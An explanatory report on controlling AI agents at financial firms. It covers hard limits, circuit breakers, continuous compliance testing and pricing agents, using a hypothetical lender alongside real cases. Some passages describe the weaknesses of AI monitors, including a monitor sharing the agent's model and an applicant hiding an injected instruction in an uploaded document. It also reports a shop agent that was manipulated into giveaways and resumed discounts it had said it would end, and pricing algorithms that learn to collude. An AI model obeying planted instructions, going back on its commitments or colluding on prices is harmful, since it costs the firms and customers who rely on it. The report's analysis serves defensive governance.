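The US federal rule *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers to reject an order before it reaches the market if it would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject apparent duplicates, and orders whose price or size exceeds sensible limits, either singly or "over a short period of time". With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself and can't rely on a customer's assurance that it has its own. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls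 comply.

In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The wording was a drafting mistake that the chief executive did not notice. A more serious weakness was that the compliance department's review had mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) had brought under the rule.

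So a legal duty to have preventive controls did not prevent the loss, because Knight had not built all of them. More recent evidence suggests that firms can build them. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten trading firms and found that all of them had adequate controls before each trade. At many of them, an order that breached a control could not leave the firm's gateway. Automatic checks are therefore practical even at trading speed, though a share order is easier to check than a loan because its price and size are just numbers.

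### One loan, step by step

The self-employed plumber from earlier sections applies for £12,000 to buy a van, and the lender's credit agent decides to approve the loan. A lender with good preventive controls treats that decision as a proposal and puts it through several checks.

1. The lender's software identifies the agent and looks up its permissions. The credit agent may read credit files and offer loans of up to £15,000. It may not write off debts or change a customer's bank details, so any request to do so fails here.
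2. Separate software, which the agent cannot edit, compares the proposal with the lending rules. For example, the interest rate must be below the legal maximum and the file must contain an affordability calculation. If no rule permits the action, the software blocks it.
3. The software applies limits on value and speed. The agent may lend at most £500,000 an hour across all applicants. It normally lends about £375,000, so there is room for the plumber's £12,000.
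4. Because the loan is above £10,000, it goes to an underwriter, who can approve, change or refuse it.
5. The lender's payment system pays out the amount that the underwriter approved. If the connection drops and the agent sends the request again, the system recognises the duplicate and does not pay twice.
6. A log records the proposal, the version of the rules that applied, the underwriter's name and the result.
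7. A circuit breaker, which halts an agent automatically when a measured limit is crossed, adds the loan to its running totals.

The automatic checks run before the underwriter's review so that nobody spends time on a loan the rules forbid. If the agent approves 1,800 loans a day and 2% of them exceed £10,000, underwriters have 36 loans to review. At 15 minutes each, that takes nine hours, slightly more than one person's working day. Reviewing all 3,000 applications would take 100 people.

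These checks do much less for the plumber if the agent refuses the loan. A refusal commits no money, so it can't exceed a value limit and no underwriter sees it. A lender that designed its controls only around its own losses would leave wrongly refused applicants almost unprotected. To protect them, it would need separate rules for refusals, such as sending a refusal to an underwriter when the applicant's stated income doesn't match the bank statements.

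### Why a prompt is not a limit

A lender's policy might require an underwriter to approve every loan above £10,000. The easiest way to apply this rule to an agent is to put it in the prompt, the written instructions the agent's language model works from. The agent will probably follow the rule, but the model interprets it together with the rest of its input, including the applicant's letters and bank statements, and nothing outside the model blocks the loan if the model misapplies the rule.

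If the pricing agent obeyed an instruction in 99.9% of its 12,000 daily quotes, it would still disobey it 12 times a day. Separate software that checks the loan amount against the £10,000 limit applies the limit the same way every time. The instruction is still worth including, because an agent that takes the limit into account will propose fewer loans that the software has to block.

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of this kind of separate software, called AgenticRei. Deontic policies state what someone may, must or must not do. AgenticRei intercepts each action an agent proposes and reduces it to the actor, the operation and the target. The action goes ahead only if a matching rule permits it and no higher-priority rule forbids it. The action is also blocked if the software fails or takes too long.

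In one of their examples, which resembles the lender's £10,000 rule, a payments agent may make a high-value payment only with approval from the company's treasury. If the payment also exceeds a legal reporting threshold, permission comes with a duty to report it to the authorities, and the software tracks the deadline. To let the agent make larger payments, the company has to change the written rule, which leaves a record. Otherwise, Joshi and colleagues warn, companies can loosen an agent's limits bit by bit until a cautious pilot has become a high-risk system that nobody approved.

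Rules can also refer to categories. If the lender forbids its agent to close vulnerable customers' accounts, and classifies recently bereaved people as vulnerable in its records, the rule covers them without naming them. The lender still has to classify each customer correctly.

Joshi and colleagues found that the prototype took less than 10 milliseconds to check an action on one computer, so checking the lender's 20,000 daily decisions would add at most 200 seconds of computing a day. They did not measure how many harmful actions it stopped, or how often agents break rules in their prompts. The prototype only simulated the check that an approval was genuine.

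### Permission and good judgement

An agent can have permission to do something and still be wrong to do it. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that may issue refunds up to a certain amount. A refund below that amount might still need a manager's approval or the customer's consent, or it might fall in a period when the company has suspended refunds.

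Their framework, AgentBound, therefore checks each action against three sets of rules, which cover the agent's permissions, its owner's instructions, and the effects of the action, including whether anyone can reverse it. Each check produces a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the strictest verdict applies. The plumber's £12,000 loan is within the agent's £15,000 limit, but the head of credit's instructions require a review above £10,000, so the loan goes to an underwriter. The agent could not make a £16,000 loan even with an underwriter's approval, because that amount exceeds its limit.

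AgentBound also produces a signed receipt for each decision, which records the version of the rules used. An auditor can later run the same action through the same rules and see whether the verdict was correct. For agents that run for months, the framework issues short-lived permissions for each round of work and fetches the latest rules each time. If the head of credit tightened a limit, the agent's next round would apply the new limit.

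Kaul and colleagues have designed a test to measure how many forbidden actions get through, but have not yet reported results. They acknowledge that the framework is only as good as the rules people write for it. The best evidence that checks outside the model work comes from trading, where the rules are simpler. In June 2026, a Bank of England forum of financial and technology firms thought the technology for building such guardrails was increasingly well established. Turning a vague policy into precise rules is probably harder, and Joshi and colleagues say it takes expertise in both governance and logic.

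### Circuit breakers and stopping an agent

A rate limit blocks decisions above the limit and lets the agent continue, while a circuit breaker stops the agent until someone restarts it. The breaker's trigger must be something that can be measured without first identifying which decisions are wrong.

For the pricing agent, the breaker could track the total value of its discounts. Suppose 360 customers a day qualify for a genuine £20 loyalty discount, an average of £300 an hour. Without the £5 cap, the faulty discounts add another £400 an hour. If the lender sets the breaker at £600 for any 60-minute period, it halts the agent about 45 minutes after the fault begins, when the lender has lost £300 to faulty discounts.

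This threshold would be too crude in practice. In an hour with twice the usual number of quotes, genuine discounts alone would reach £600, and the breaker would halt an agent that was working correctly. The average discount per quote would be a better measure because a higher number of quotes doesn't by itself raise it.

Automatic halts are most useful when people would hesitate. Knight's staff could have cut the connection to the market, but they tried to repair the router first. The lender should decide in advance who can stop each agent, and make clear that they may do so before they know the cause. A person should also decide when to restart the agent, since a breaker that resets itself after ten minutes could let the same fault occur repeatedly.

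The British trading rules in *Resilience of Trading Systems* require an investment firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. A lender would similarly need a record of which agent made each loan offer to withdraw one agent's unaccepted offers without withdrawing those of other agents.

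Stopping an agent can cause harm. Members of the Bank of England forum worried in February 2026 that a kill switch might disrupt critical functions such as payments. They also thought agents might act too fast for existing circuit breakers and kill switches. The lender can reduce the disruption by stopping only part of an agent's work. If the fault affects self-employed applicants, the credit agent could continue with everyone else while underwriters handle the 450 self-employed applications a day. That would take 15 underwriters, so the ten the lender has kept would fall behind, but far less than if they had to handle all 3,000.

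*When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026), a paper for boards by the consultancy KPMG, suggests that directors ask whether management has tested its methods for overriding and shutting down agents. A realistic test would be to stop a live agent for an hour on an ordinary working day and check whether customers still get an answer.

### Limits set in the wrong place

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but made a mistake entering the order and created a basket worth $444 billion. The bank had many preventive controls, and according to the FCA they blocked $255 billion of the basket but let the other $189 billion through to a trading algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed and cancelled the order about 15 minutes later.

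The PRA found that the London desk had no absolute limit on the total value of a basket, although the equivalent desk in New York did. Citigroup had set the limit for each stock at $2 billion, more than 30 times the value of the whole intended sale. The bank lowered it to $250 million after the incident.

The order system produced 711 warnings. Of these, 65 were hard blocks that the trader could not override, and the rest were soft blocks. The screen showed only 18 lines at a time, and the trader could dismiss the soft blocks without reading them all. A soft block is therefore a preventive control only if somebody reads it. The lender would have the same problem if its underwriters could clear a page of warnings about a loan with one click.

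The two regulators fined Citigroup about £61.6 million in total. The case involved a human mistake, but an agent that misplaced a decimal point would have been subject to the same limits. Someone has to set each limit based on what the agent normally does, and it can be unclear who is responsible for this. In its 2025 review, the FCA found that some trading firms had not properly defined who owned their controls.

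### Small actions that add up

Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of a single order would not have stopped them. A company also needs limits on the total, and has to choose the period they cover. Each of the pricing agent's faulty quotes complies with the £5 cap, but together they cost £108,000 over 90 days. An hourly limit would not catch this, but a monthly one might.

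The same problem can arise between agents. If the lender's loan agent and credit-card agent are each allowed to lend a customer £10,000, one person could borrow £20,000, more than they can afford, without either agent exceeding its limit. AgenticRei checks each action separately, so the lender would have to supply the customer's total borrowing for each check.

### Good decisions that get blocked

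The £5 cap also affects the 360 customers a day who qualify for a £20 discount. Each loses £15, a total of £5,400 a day, whether or not the agent has a fault. On a day with the fault, the cap saves the lender £8,400. The lender would do better to allow the full £20 when its own customer records confirm that someone qualifies, and apply the £5 cap to everyone else.

If a limit blocks too many good decisions, staff will press the company to relax it. The company should track how many blocked decisions people later approve. If underwriters approve nearly every loan between £10,000 and £12,000, for instance, the head of credit may have good reason to raise the threshold to £12,000, and can do so openly.

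Blocking an action when the checking software fails is sensible for a loan payment, because the applicant can usually wait an hour. It is less sensible when the lender's routing agent is transferring a customer in financial difficulty to the specialist team, because a block could leave the customer with no help. A better default there would be to put the customer through to a call-centre worker.

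### Harms that a rule cannot describe

The agent can misread the plumber's income and still follow every rule the lender has written. It reads the bank statements, calculates affordability and refuses a loan that the calculation shows to be unaffordable. A rule can require the calculation, but compliance with it doesn't show whether the agent understood the plumber's irregular earnings. Once the lender knows about the fault, it can write a rule that sends such cases to an underwriter.

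Unfairness may also be invisible in a single decision, because each wrong refusal can look defensible on its own. The instruction "Treat customers fairly" can't be used as a check until somebody decides what counts as unfair.

The lender could ask a second AI model to judge each decision against a vague standard like this. Joshi and colleagues object that the verdict would depend on another model's interpretation, which is what separate rules are meant to avoid. The second model could still send doubtful cases to an underwriter, but the lender shouldn't treat its approval as a hard limit.

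### Actions that nobody can undo

An emergency stop doesn't undo what an agent has already done. Citigroup's trader cancelled the rest of the order, but the bank had already sold $1.4 billion of shares. The lender can't simply take back a loan once the plumber has spent it on a van, and it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's personal details to another company.

Irreversible actions therefore need stricter checks beforehand, or a delay. If the lender held every approved loan for two hours before paying it, about £750,000 would be awaiting payment at any time, and a tripped circuit breaker could stop all of it. Most borrowers would barely notice the delay, but it would not help applicants the agent had wrongly refused.

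### What detection still has to do

Some faults will always be too small to trigger the limits. If each faulty discount cost £10 instead of £40, the pricing agent's discounts would total only £400 an hour, and the £600 circuit breaker would never trip. The lender would still lose £2,400 a day, or £216,000 over 90 days. Only monitoring or a review of past quotes would find this fault or the agent's mistakes about self-employed applicants.

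Somebody also has to check that the preventive controls work. Citigroup had tested its trading systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them. The lender could regularly send a fake £16,000 loan through the whole sequence to make sure something blocks it. It could also track how many real actions the software blocks, since a sudden rise could mean that the agent has changed and a fall to zero could mean that someone has disconnected the check.

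The market access rule also requires detective controls. Brokers must give their surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades and review their controls at least once a year. These reviews should look for other ways the same kind of failure could happen. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to produce real quotes. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether other systems could also send faulty orders, and the router failed ten months later.

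After a fault in an agent, the lender has to find everyone affected, correct the decisions made about them and pay any compensation. Limits on future decisions can't do this, so the lender depends on its logs. The Bank of England forum suggested that firms work out beforehand what evidence they would need to diagnose each kind of failure, and which controls would contain it. It also warned that an error shared by many firms may spread slowly and become visible only when someone compares the firms. If 50 lenders bought the same credit agent, each might see only a slight fall in approvals for self-employed people and blame the economy.

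## Checking compliance continuously

An AI agent can stay within every limit its company has set and still break the law, so someone has to review its decisions afterward. Often a compliance officer reads a sample of a few dozen files each month or quarter. Continuous compliance means testing decisions against legal and internal rules as the agent makes them. At the hypothetical lender, software would test all 20,000 of a day's decisions within minutes or hours.

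The idea comes from what became known as continuous auditing. In 1991 Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper described a system that AT&T Bell Laboratories had developed for the telephone company's internal auditors, who had to examine large databases with no paper records behind them. The system drew figures from the company's systems while they were running, compared them with what the auditors expected and raised an alarm when they differed too much. A business often runs its own compliance tests, so an auditor, who is supposed to be independent of the business, still has to check that those tests work.

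### From a legal duty to a record

FCA rules require a lender to make a reasonable assessment of whether a borrower can afford a loan. Software can't test "reasonable", so the lender's lawyers and credit staff have to agree on a narrower test that it can run. They might decide that the income figure in each affordability calculation must be within 10% of the applicant's average monthly deposits. Separate software would calculate that average from six months of bank statements.

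General standards don't help much with this step. Joshi and colleagues point to a certification standard that requires companies to prevent unauthorised actions by agents but doesn't specify how.

Suppose the self-employed plumber's deposits average £3,000 a month, but the agent records an income of £2,100 and refuses the loan. The test can detect this error only if the lender has logged the £2,100, the statements the agent read and the version of the model it used. Joshi and colleagues' prototype records which rule applied to each action and which version of the rules was in force. But it logs only the names of the facts it checked, not their values, so an investigator couldn't fully reconstruct a decision from the log. The lender would also have to store the values, and protect them because they are customers' financial details.

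One failed test is weak evidence of a fault, because the plumber's deposits might include a loan from a relative. If about 14 of the 450 self-employed applications fail on a normal day, the lender could set an alert for 30 failures in a day. When the fault is present, nearly all of these applications fail, so at about 19 applications an hour the alert goes off in under two hours.

The alert goes to the head of credit, the agent's named owner, with a deadline for responding. If the deadline passes without a response, the alert should go to someone more senior. After reading ten of the failed files and seeing that the agent is ignoring irregular payments, the head of credit sends self-employed applicants to underwriters until the technical team has fixed the fault.

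The lender also has to reopen the applications the agent got wrong. If the alert took two hours and the response another four, there are about 110 to correct, which at £200 each costs £22,000. If the errors had continued for a week, the cost would have been £630,000.

Finally, the lender keeps the alert, the owner's response, the correction and the test that the agent passed before it restarted. This evidence would help the head of credit show that they took reasonable steps, but it would be just as useful to a regulator if they had ignored the alert. People therefore have a reason to tamper with the evidence. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their log is not tamper-evident, so somebody with enough access might change an old entry unnoticed.

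### What a sample can miss

The chance that a random sample contains at least one faulty file is:

chance = 1 − (1 − share faulty)^(number of files)

If 1% of the credit agent's decisions are wrong, it makes 30 bad decisions a day. A reviewer who reads 60 files has only a 45% chance of reading at least one of them.

| Files read | 5% of decisions faulty | 1% faulty | 0.1% faulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
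| 60 | 95% | 45% | 6% |
| 299 | Almost 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 2,995 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |

The reviewer needs 299 files to have a 95% chance of including at least one with an error that affects 1% of files. If the error affects one file in 1,000, the reviewer needs 2,995, nearly as many as the agent decides in a day.

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every fault, which is optimistic. If they notice only half, the chance of finding an error that affects 1% of files in a sample of 60 falls to 26%, and they would need to check 598 files to reach 95%.

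The fault affecting self-employed applicants is common enough to appear in almost any sample. About nine of 60 random files would come from self-employed people, but each refusal might look reasonable on its own. Suppose underwriters used to approve 60% of these applicants and the agent approves 50%. Among nine people, that is a difference of about one approval, which could easily be chance. Among all 450 in a day, the lender would expect 270 approvals and get 225. Chance would rarely move the total by more than about 20, so one day's figures would justify an investigation.

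Testing every decision finds patterns that a sample is too small to show. But automated tests check only for faults somebody has thought of, and a person reading files may notice something nobody expected, so the lender should keep reading a random sample even if it tests every decision automatically.

### Measuring drift

Lenders have long used the population stability index (PSI) to check whether the people applying for credit still resemble those on whom they built or tested a model. They divide applicants into bands, such as income bands, and compare each band's share today with its share at the time of the test:

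PSI = sum over all bands of (share now − share then) × ln(share now ÷ share then)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if nothing has changed, and both a growing band and a shrinking one increase it. Suppose the lender tested its agent in March and checks again in June:

| Monthly income | Share in March | Share in June | Contribution to PSI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under £1,500 | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
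| £1,500 to £3,000 | 50% | 45% | 0.005 |
| Over £3,000 | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.130 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 is worth a closer look, and anything above 0.25 is a large shift. These thresholds work badly with small samples. If the lender divided only 60 applicants into ten bands, chance alone would produce a PSI of about 0.15 on average.

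A PSI of 0.13 shows that more low-income people are applying, not that the agent is treating them wrongly. A worse problem is that if the supplier changes the model while the same kinds of people keep applying, the PSI for incomes stays near zero however badly the agent behaves. To catch this, the lender can also calculate the index for the agent's decisions and give the agent the same 500 old applications every night to see whether its answers change.

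None of these checks would find a fault that was already there when the lender took its first measurements. If the agent misread self-employed income from its first day, its decisions in June would match those in March. The lender has to compare the agent's decisions with something outside the agent, such as the underwriters' old approval rates.

### The cost of testing everything

A statistical test run daily at the 5% level raises a false alarm on average one day in 20 when nothing is wrong. If the lender tracks ten measures for each of 20 customer groups, it runs 200 tests a day and should expect ten false alarms a day (200 × 0.05). If the tests are independent, almost every day will have at least one. If the tests overlap, for instance because some customers belong to several groups, the average is still ten but the alarms tend to come in bunches.

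Ten false alarms a day take five hours to investigate at half an hour each. If a real fault appears once a month, staff will investigate about 300 false alarms for every real one. They will probably stop looking carefully long before the real one appears, much as Knight Capital's staff left emails about its faulty router unread.

Exact rules don't have this problem. A loan's interest rate either exceeds the legal maximum or it doesn't, so the lender can check every loan without false alarms from chance.

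For statistical tests, the lender could divide the 5% level by the number of tests, a method called the Bonferroni correction. Each test would then use a level of 0.025%, and the whole set would produce a false alarm about once every 20 days. However, the stricter tests would miss more real faults. If approvals of self-employed applicants fell from 60% to 55%, a test at the 5% level would have about a 70% chance of detecting the drop on any given day, compared with only about 10% for the stricter test.

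More data largely solves that. The stricter test would catch the same fall about 99% of the time if it were applied to a whole week's 3,150 self-employed applications. A lender could therefore run strict tests every day to find large, sudden faults and repeat them on weekly totals to find smaller ones. It would also make sense to tolerate more false alarms where a missed fault would do serious harm.

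### Guidance written for stable models

Banks already had procedures for checking models, but those procedures suit a model that stays the same until the bank changes it. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It asked banks to have people independent of a model's developers validate it before use, then to monitor it and review it at least once a year.

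Validating a version before approving it works well for a credit-scoring formula, because the validator can see how each input affects the score and compare past predictions with what borrowers repaid. SR 11-7 also expected banks to test an approved model again after a material change.

Nearly every part of this procedure is harder to apply to an agent. A validator can't read a language model as they would a formula, and there may be no single estimate to compare with the outcome, because the agent produces a series of actions. If the supplier updates the underlying model every three months, an annual review covers only one version in four.

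American regulators replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance on 17 April 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes fixed rules that have no statistical or economic theory behind them. A lender might automate a credit decision with fixed rules, a predictive model or an agent, and of these the guidance covers only the predictive model. If a bank's agent consults a credit score, the bank would apply the guidance to the model that produces the score but would have to devise its own checks for what the agent does with it.

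The guidance sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers, and the OCC says it will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), good practice will vary with a bank's risks and its use of models.

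Regulators had a reasonable case for leaving agents out, since detailed guidance on them might have been out of date within months. But Joshi and colleagues note that each bank is still responsible under the guidance for governing the systems it does not cover, including agents. An opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), objects that bankers must now resolve many of the concerns about agents on their own. The regulators planned to ask the industry for information about agents, and on 9 July the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

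Britain's model risk principles for banks do not exclude agents. The PRA issued the principles, SS1/23, in 2023, and they apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Breeden (2026) told Parliament's Treasury Committee in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the principles apply to any technology but deliberately include factors relevant to AI. The PRA had discussed independent validation and ongoing monitoring with the chief risk officers of some of the largest firms, and the Bank of England intended to build on the principles during 2026.

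Banks seem to like the principles in SS1/23 better than the validation methods they have built around them. Several participants in the Bank of England roundtables called SS1/23 pragmatic, though they had doubts about traditional validation. They also said that a shortage of AI expertise in risk teams could delay new systems.

Firms often classify generative AI systems as high risk under SS1/23, according to the Bank of England minutes of a June 2026 forum. A lender might then have to apply much the same controls to a tool that drafts letters as to an agent that refuses loans. Some members wanted firms to take mitigating factors into account. Another questioned whether complexity alone should decide the classification, since firms have used complex models before and the new difficulty is unpredictable outputs. Firms have an obvious interest in lighter controls, but the argument against relying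 on complexity alone is a good one, because a simple agent that can refuse 3,000 loans deserves more attention than a complex one that summarises meetings.

### When to test again

If approval applies only to the system the lender tested, the lender needs to decide which changes end that approval. Four kinds of change should trigger a new test.

| Change | Example at the lender | What to test |
| --- | --- | --- |
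| New model version | The supplier updates the model that reads bank statements | Old and new versions on the same past applications |
| New tool | The agent can now request tax records | Whether it asks only when it should, and what it does if the request fails |
| New data source | The lender switches to another credit bureau | Whether applicants get the same decision with either bureau's data |
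| New customer group | The lender starts offering loans to students | Student applications that experienced underwriters have already decided |

Changing the agent's instructions or limits can matter just as much. To keep the limits from rising unnoticed through small increases, a lender could require a new test whenever the total increase since the last full test reaches a set amount.

Suppose the lender runs 1,000 past applications through a new model version and gets 30 new refusals and ten new approvals. The approval rate has fallen by only two percentage points. An underwriter can read all 40 changed files in a day or so, and may find that most of the new refusals went to self-employed people. The lender should also run the old version twice. If the two runs differ on 35 applications, much of the difference between the versions may be noise.

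The June forum recommended testing both the whole system and its parts, because suppliers can update their models independently. If one model reads the bank statements and another makes the decision, a test of the whole system might show that refusals have risen without showing which model caused the increase.

The lender can schedule these tests only if it knows about the change. Members of the same forum complained in February that suppliers often change their systems at short notice, according to the Bank of England. Legal 500 reports that 81% of firms in the 2026 survey of British financial firms relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements for highly material systems from outside suppliers. The lender's nightly run of 500 old applications would give it some protection against unannounced changes.

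### What the FCA has asked for

In October 2026 the FCA said that agents need continuous, conditional assurance, as The Paypers (2026) reports. "Conditional" probably means that an approval lasts only while the circumstances it was based on stay the same. The lender might approve its credit agent, running a particular model version, for loans of up to £15,000 to employed and self-employed people, for as long as the agent passes its weekly tests. If the supplier installed a new version, the approval would lapse until the lender had tested it.

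The FCA's examples of good practice include continuous monitoring, clearly defined triggers for escalating a problem, and enough contact with suppliers to plan for model updates, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The Paypers reports that the FCA also found firms that had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed. Such a firm might run a full set of daily tests designed for the way its agent used to work.

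Since August 2026 the FCA has also let companies connect their systems to its rulebook free of charge and receive the rules in a structured, machine-readable form, according to its *Launch of Handbook API*. (An API lets one program request data from another.) HSF Kramer's *Daily FSR update 6 August 2026* (2026) says firms may be able to match rules to their products and compare current rules with future versions. If the lender records which rule each of its tests depends on, it can find the tests that need rewriting before a new rule takes effect.

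Making rules machine-readable still isn't enough to test compliance. One of the FCA's principles reads, "A firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers." The lender's software can retrieve that sentence, but people have to decide what a good outcome is for a plumber who wants a van.

### Duties that resist coding

Fairness is probably the hardest duty to turn into a test. The lender can compare approval rates between groups, but the comparison doesn't prove whether any particular decision was fair. The duty to avoid foreseeable harm is also hard to test, because the lender can only write tests for harms that somebody has foreseen.

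The lender can still test for signs of trouble, such as a rise in complaints or in decisions that underwriters reverse on appeal. A person then has to judge whether the duty has been broken. Telling the board that the agent is "98% compliant" because it passed 98% of its tests would be a mistake, since the untested duties may matter most to customers.

A test can also lose its value once people start working towards it, a problem often called Goodhart's law. Suppose the supplier learns that the lender compares the agent's income figures with average deposits. The supplier could adjust the agent to copy the average, and the agent would pass every time. But if the plumber's deposits include £6,000 lent by a brother, the average overstates the plumber's income by £1,000 a month, and the agent may approve a loan the plumber can't afford.

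People inside the company can do this too, as Boeing's workers did when they certified unfinished steps as complete. A head of credit who was tired of alerts, or whose bonus depended on keeping the agent running, could raise the threshold from 30 failed files to 100. Someone else should therefore have to approve changes, and the supplier shouldn't know all the tests. The lender should also look at results that are harder to manipulate, such as repayment records. But missed repayments take months to appear, and the lender will have no repayment records for the people the agent refused.

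### AI systems that monitor agents

Where a duty is too vague for an exact rule, a company can have a second AI system read the agent's decisions and flag doubtful ones for people to review. This could save a lot of work. Suppose 30 of the day's 3,000 credit decisions are wrong, and the second system flags 27 of them along with 2% of the correct ones. People then review about 86 files, of which 27 are faulty. At six minutes each, this takes less than nine hours, compared with 300 hours for reviewing every decision.

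That calculation holds only if the monitor is good at finding the agent's particular mistakes. If both systems run on the same language model, the monitor may misread the plumber's income in the same way and approve the refusal. A firm could easily use the same model for both by accident, because the market is concentrated. Lewis Silkin reports that the three largest model providers accounted for 54% of the model-provider relationships that firms reported in the 2026 survey.

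Buying the monitor from a different company helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly similar errors even when different companies had built them.

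A monitor that shares the agent's inputs may share its weaknesses. An applicant might fool both by hiding an instruction in an uploaded document that tells any AI system reading it to treat the stated income as verified. An agent that monitors itself is even less reliable, for the same reason that an instruction in a prompt is not a firm limit.

A better monitor would use different evidence. Software that only adds up deposits can't misinterpret the plumber's letter, because it doesn't use it. The lender can also add files with known errors to the monitor's queue, as it might with human reviewers, and count how many the monitor catches. Those files should include errors the agent is likely to make, since a monitor that catches obvious errors may still miss those.

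### Whether continuous monitoring finds faults sooner

The arithmetic strongly favours continuous monitoring if the tests check for the right things. Research on fraud provides some evidence from practice. In its 2024 report on cases investigated by its members, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that frauds typically cost about half as much and lasted about half as long at organisations that proactively monitored their data.

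This doesn't prove that monitoring caused the difference, because organisations that monitor their data probably have better controls in general. Automated monitoring first detected only about 5% of the cases, while 43% came to light through a tip, often from an employee. An agent's faults may be easier to detect than fraud, since the agent usually isn't trying to hide them. But the agent has no colleague who might notice something odd and report it. The lender would depend more on customers for tips, so it should make complaining easy and test whether complaints about its agents are rising.

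How much harm monitoring prevents also depends on how quickly somebody responds. If the alert about self-employed applicants goes off at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody reads it until 8 a.m. on Monday, the agent gets about 1,160 more applications wrong, which cost about £232,000 to put right. The lender could avoid most of that by having someone on call at weekends with the authority to stop the agent.

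## Agents that set prices

Limits and continuous tests need a standard, and for prices the standard is often unclear. A 14% quote from the hypothetical lender might be a fair price for a risky borrower, a mistake, or the result of several lenders' agents no longer undercutting each other.

### What a pricing agent works with

The lender's pricing agent receives an applicant's credit file, the lender's own costs, the rates that rivals advertise and a record of which past quotes customers accepted. Its goal is profit, so it looks for the rate with the highest expected value:

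expected profit = chance the customer accepts × profit if they do

Suppose an applicant has a 40% chance of accepting a loan at 12%, which would earn the lender £150, and a 25% chance of accepting it at 14%, which would earn £250. The first quote is worth £60 on average and the second £62.50, so the agent quotes 14%. If the applicant haggles in the chat window, the agent can offer a discount.

A board that approves the agent takes on three risks. If the agent underestimates the lender's costs, it may lend at a loss. If rivals' agents run similar calculations and learn how the others respond, prices may stay high without any agreement between the lenders. The formula also doesn't account for whether an applicant should pay more than someone else who is just as likely to repay.

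Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) note in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu and several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools. Companies have used simpler pricing software for years.

### A shop that sold below cost

The best-known example of an agent setting loss-making prices is the office shop that Claude ran for Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic gave the agent web search, a way to contact wholesalers, a Slack channel to talk to customers and control of checkout prices. When employees started ordering tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free items. One employee asked why it gave staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were staff. The agent conceded the point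 and announced that it would end the discounts, but was offering them again within days. It also missed chances to make an easy profit, such as an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and made two changes that any business could copy. The agent could always see what it had paid for its stock, and it had to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Its prices rose, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared, according to *Project Vend* (2025).

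A third change, adding an AI "chief executive" to supervise the shopkeeper, was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributed this partly to both agents using the same model.

The Wall Street Journal reporters who later tested the shop were trying to get free goods. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that they persuaded the shop's AI agent to give away all of its stock, including a live fish. Newer models would probably resist more of these tricks, but a lender's customers have far more to gain from a cheap loan than the reporters had from free goods.

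### How prices can stay high without an agreement

Rival firms would all earn more if they all charged a high price, but each can earn even more by undercutting the rest. High prices therefore last only if undercutting doesn't pay. Firms can ensure this by punishing price cuts. When one firm cuts its price, the others cut theirs too, and they all earn less until prices recover.

Several of the experiments below use a standard market model that shows how little punishment is enough. In the model, two firms sell similar products that cost $10 each to make.

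| | Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both compete | $14.73 | $14.73 | $223 | $223 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | $19.25 | $19.25 | $337 | $337 |
| A undercuts B | $16.60 | $19.25 | $412 | $200 |

A gains $75 for one week if it undercuts B. If B responds by charging the competitive price the next week, A earns $223 that week instead of $337, a loss of $114. An agent that predicts this response, and weights next week's profit nearly as heavily as this week's, will keep its price unchanged.

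In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed that software can learn this without being told. They let two programs set prices in this market using Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of how much each one earns. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. The economists measured the result like this:

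profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

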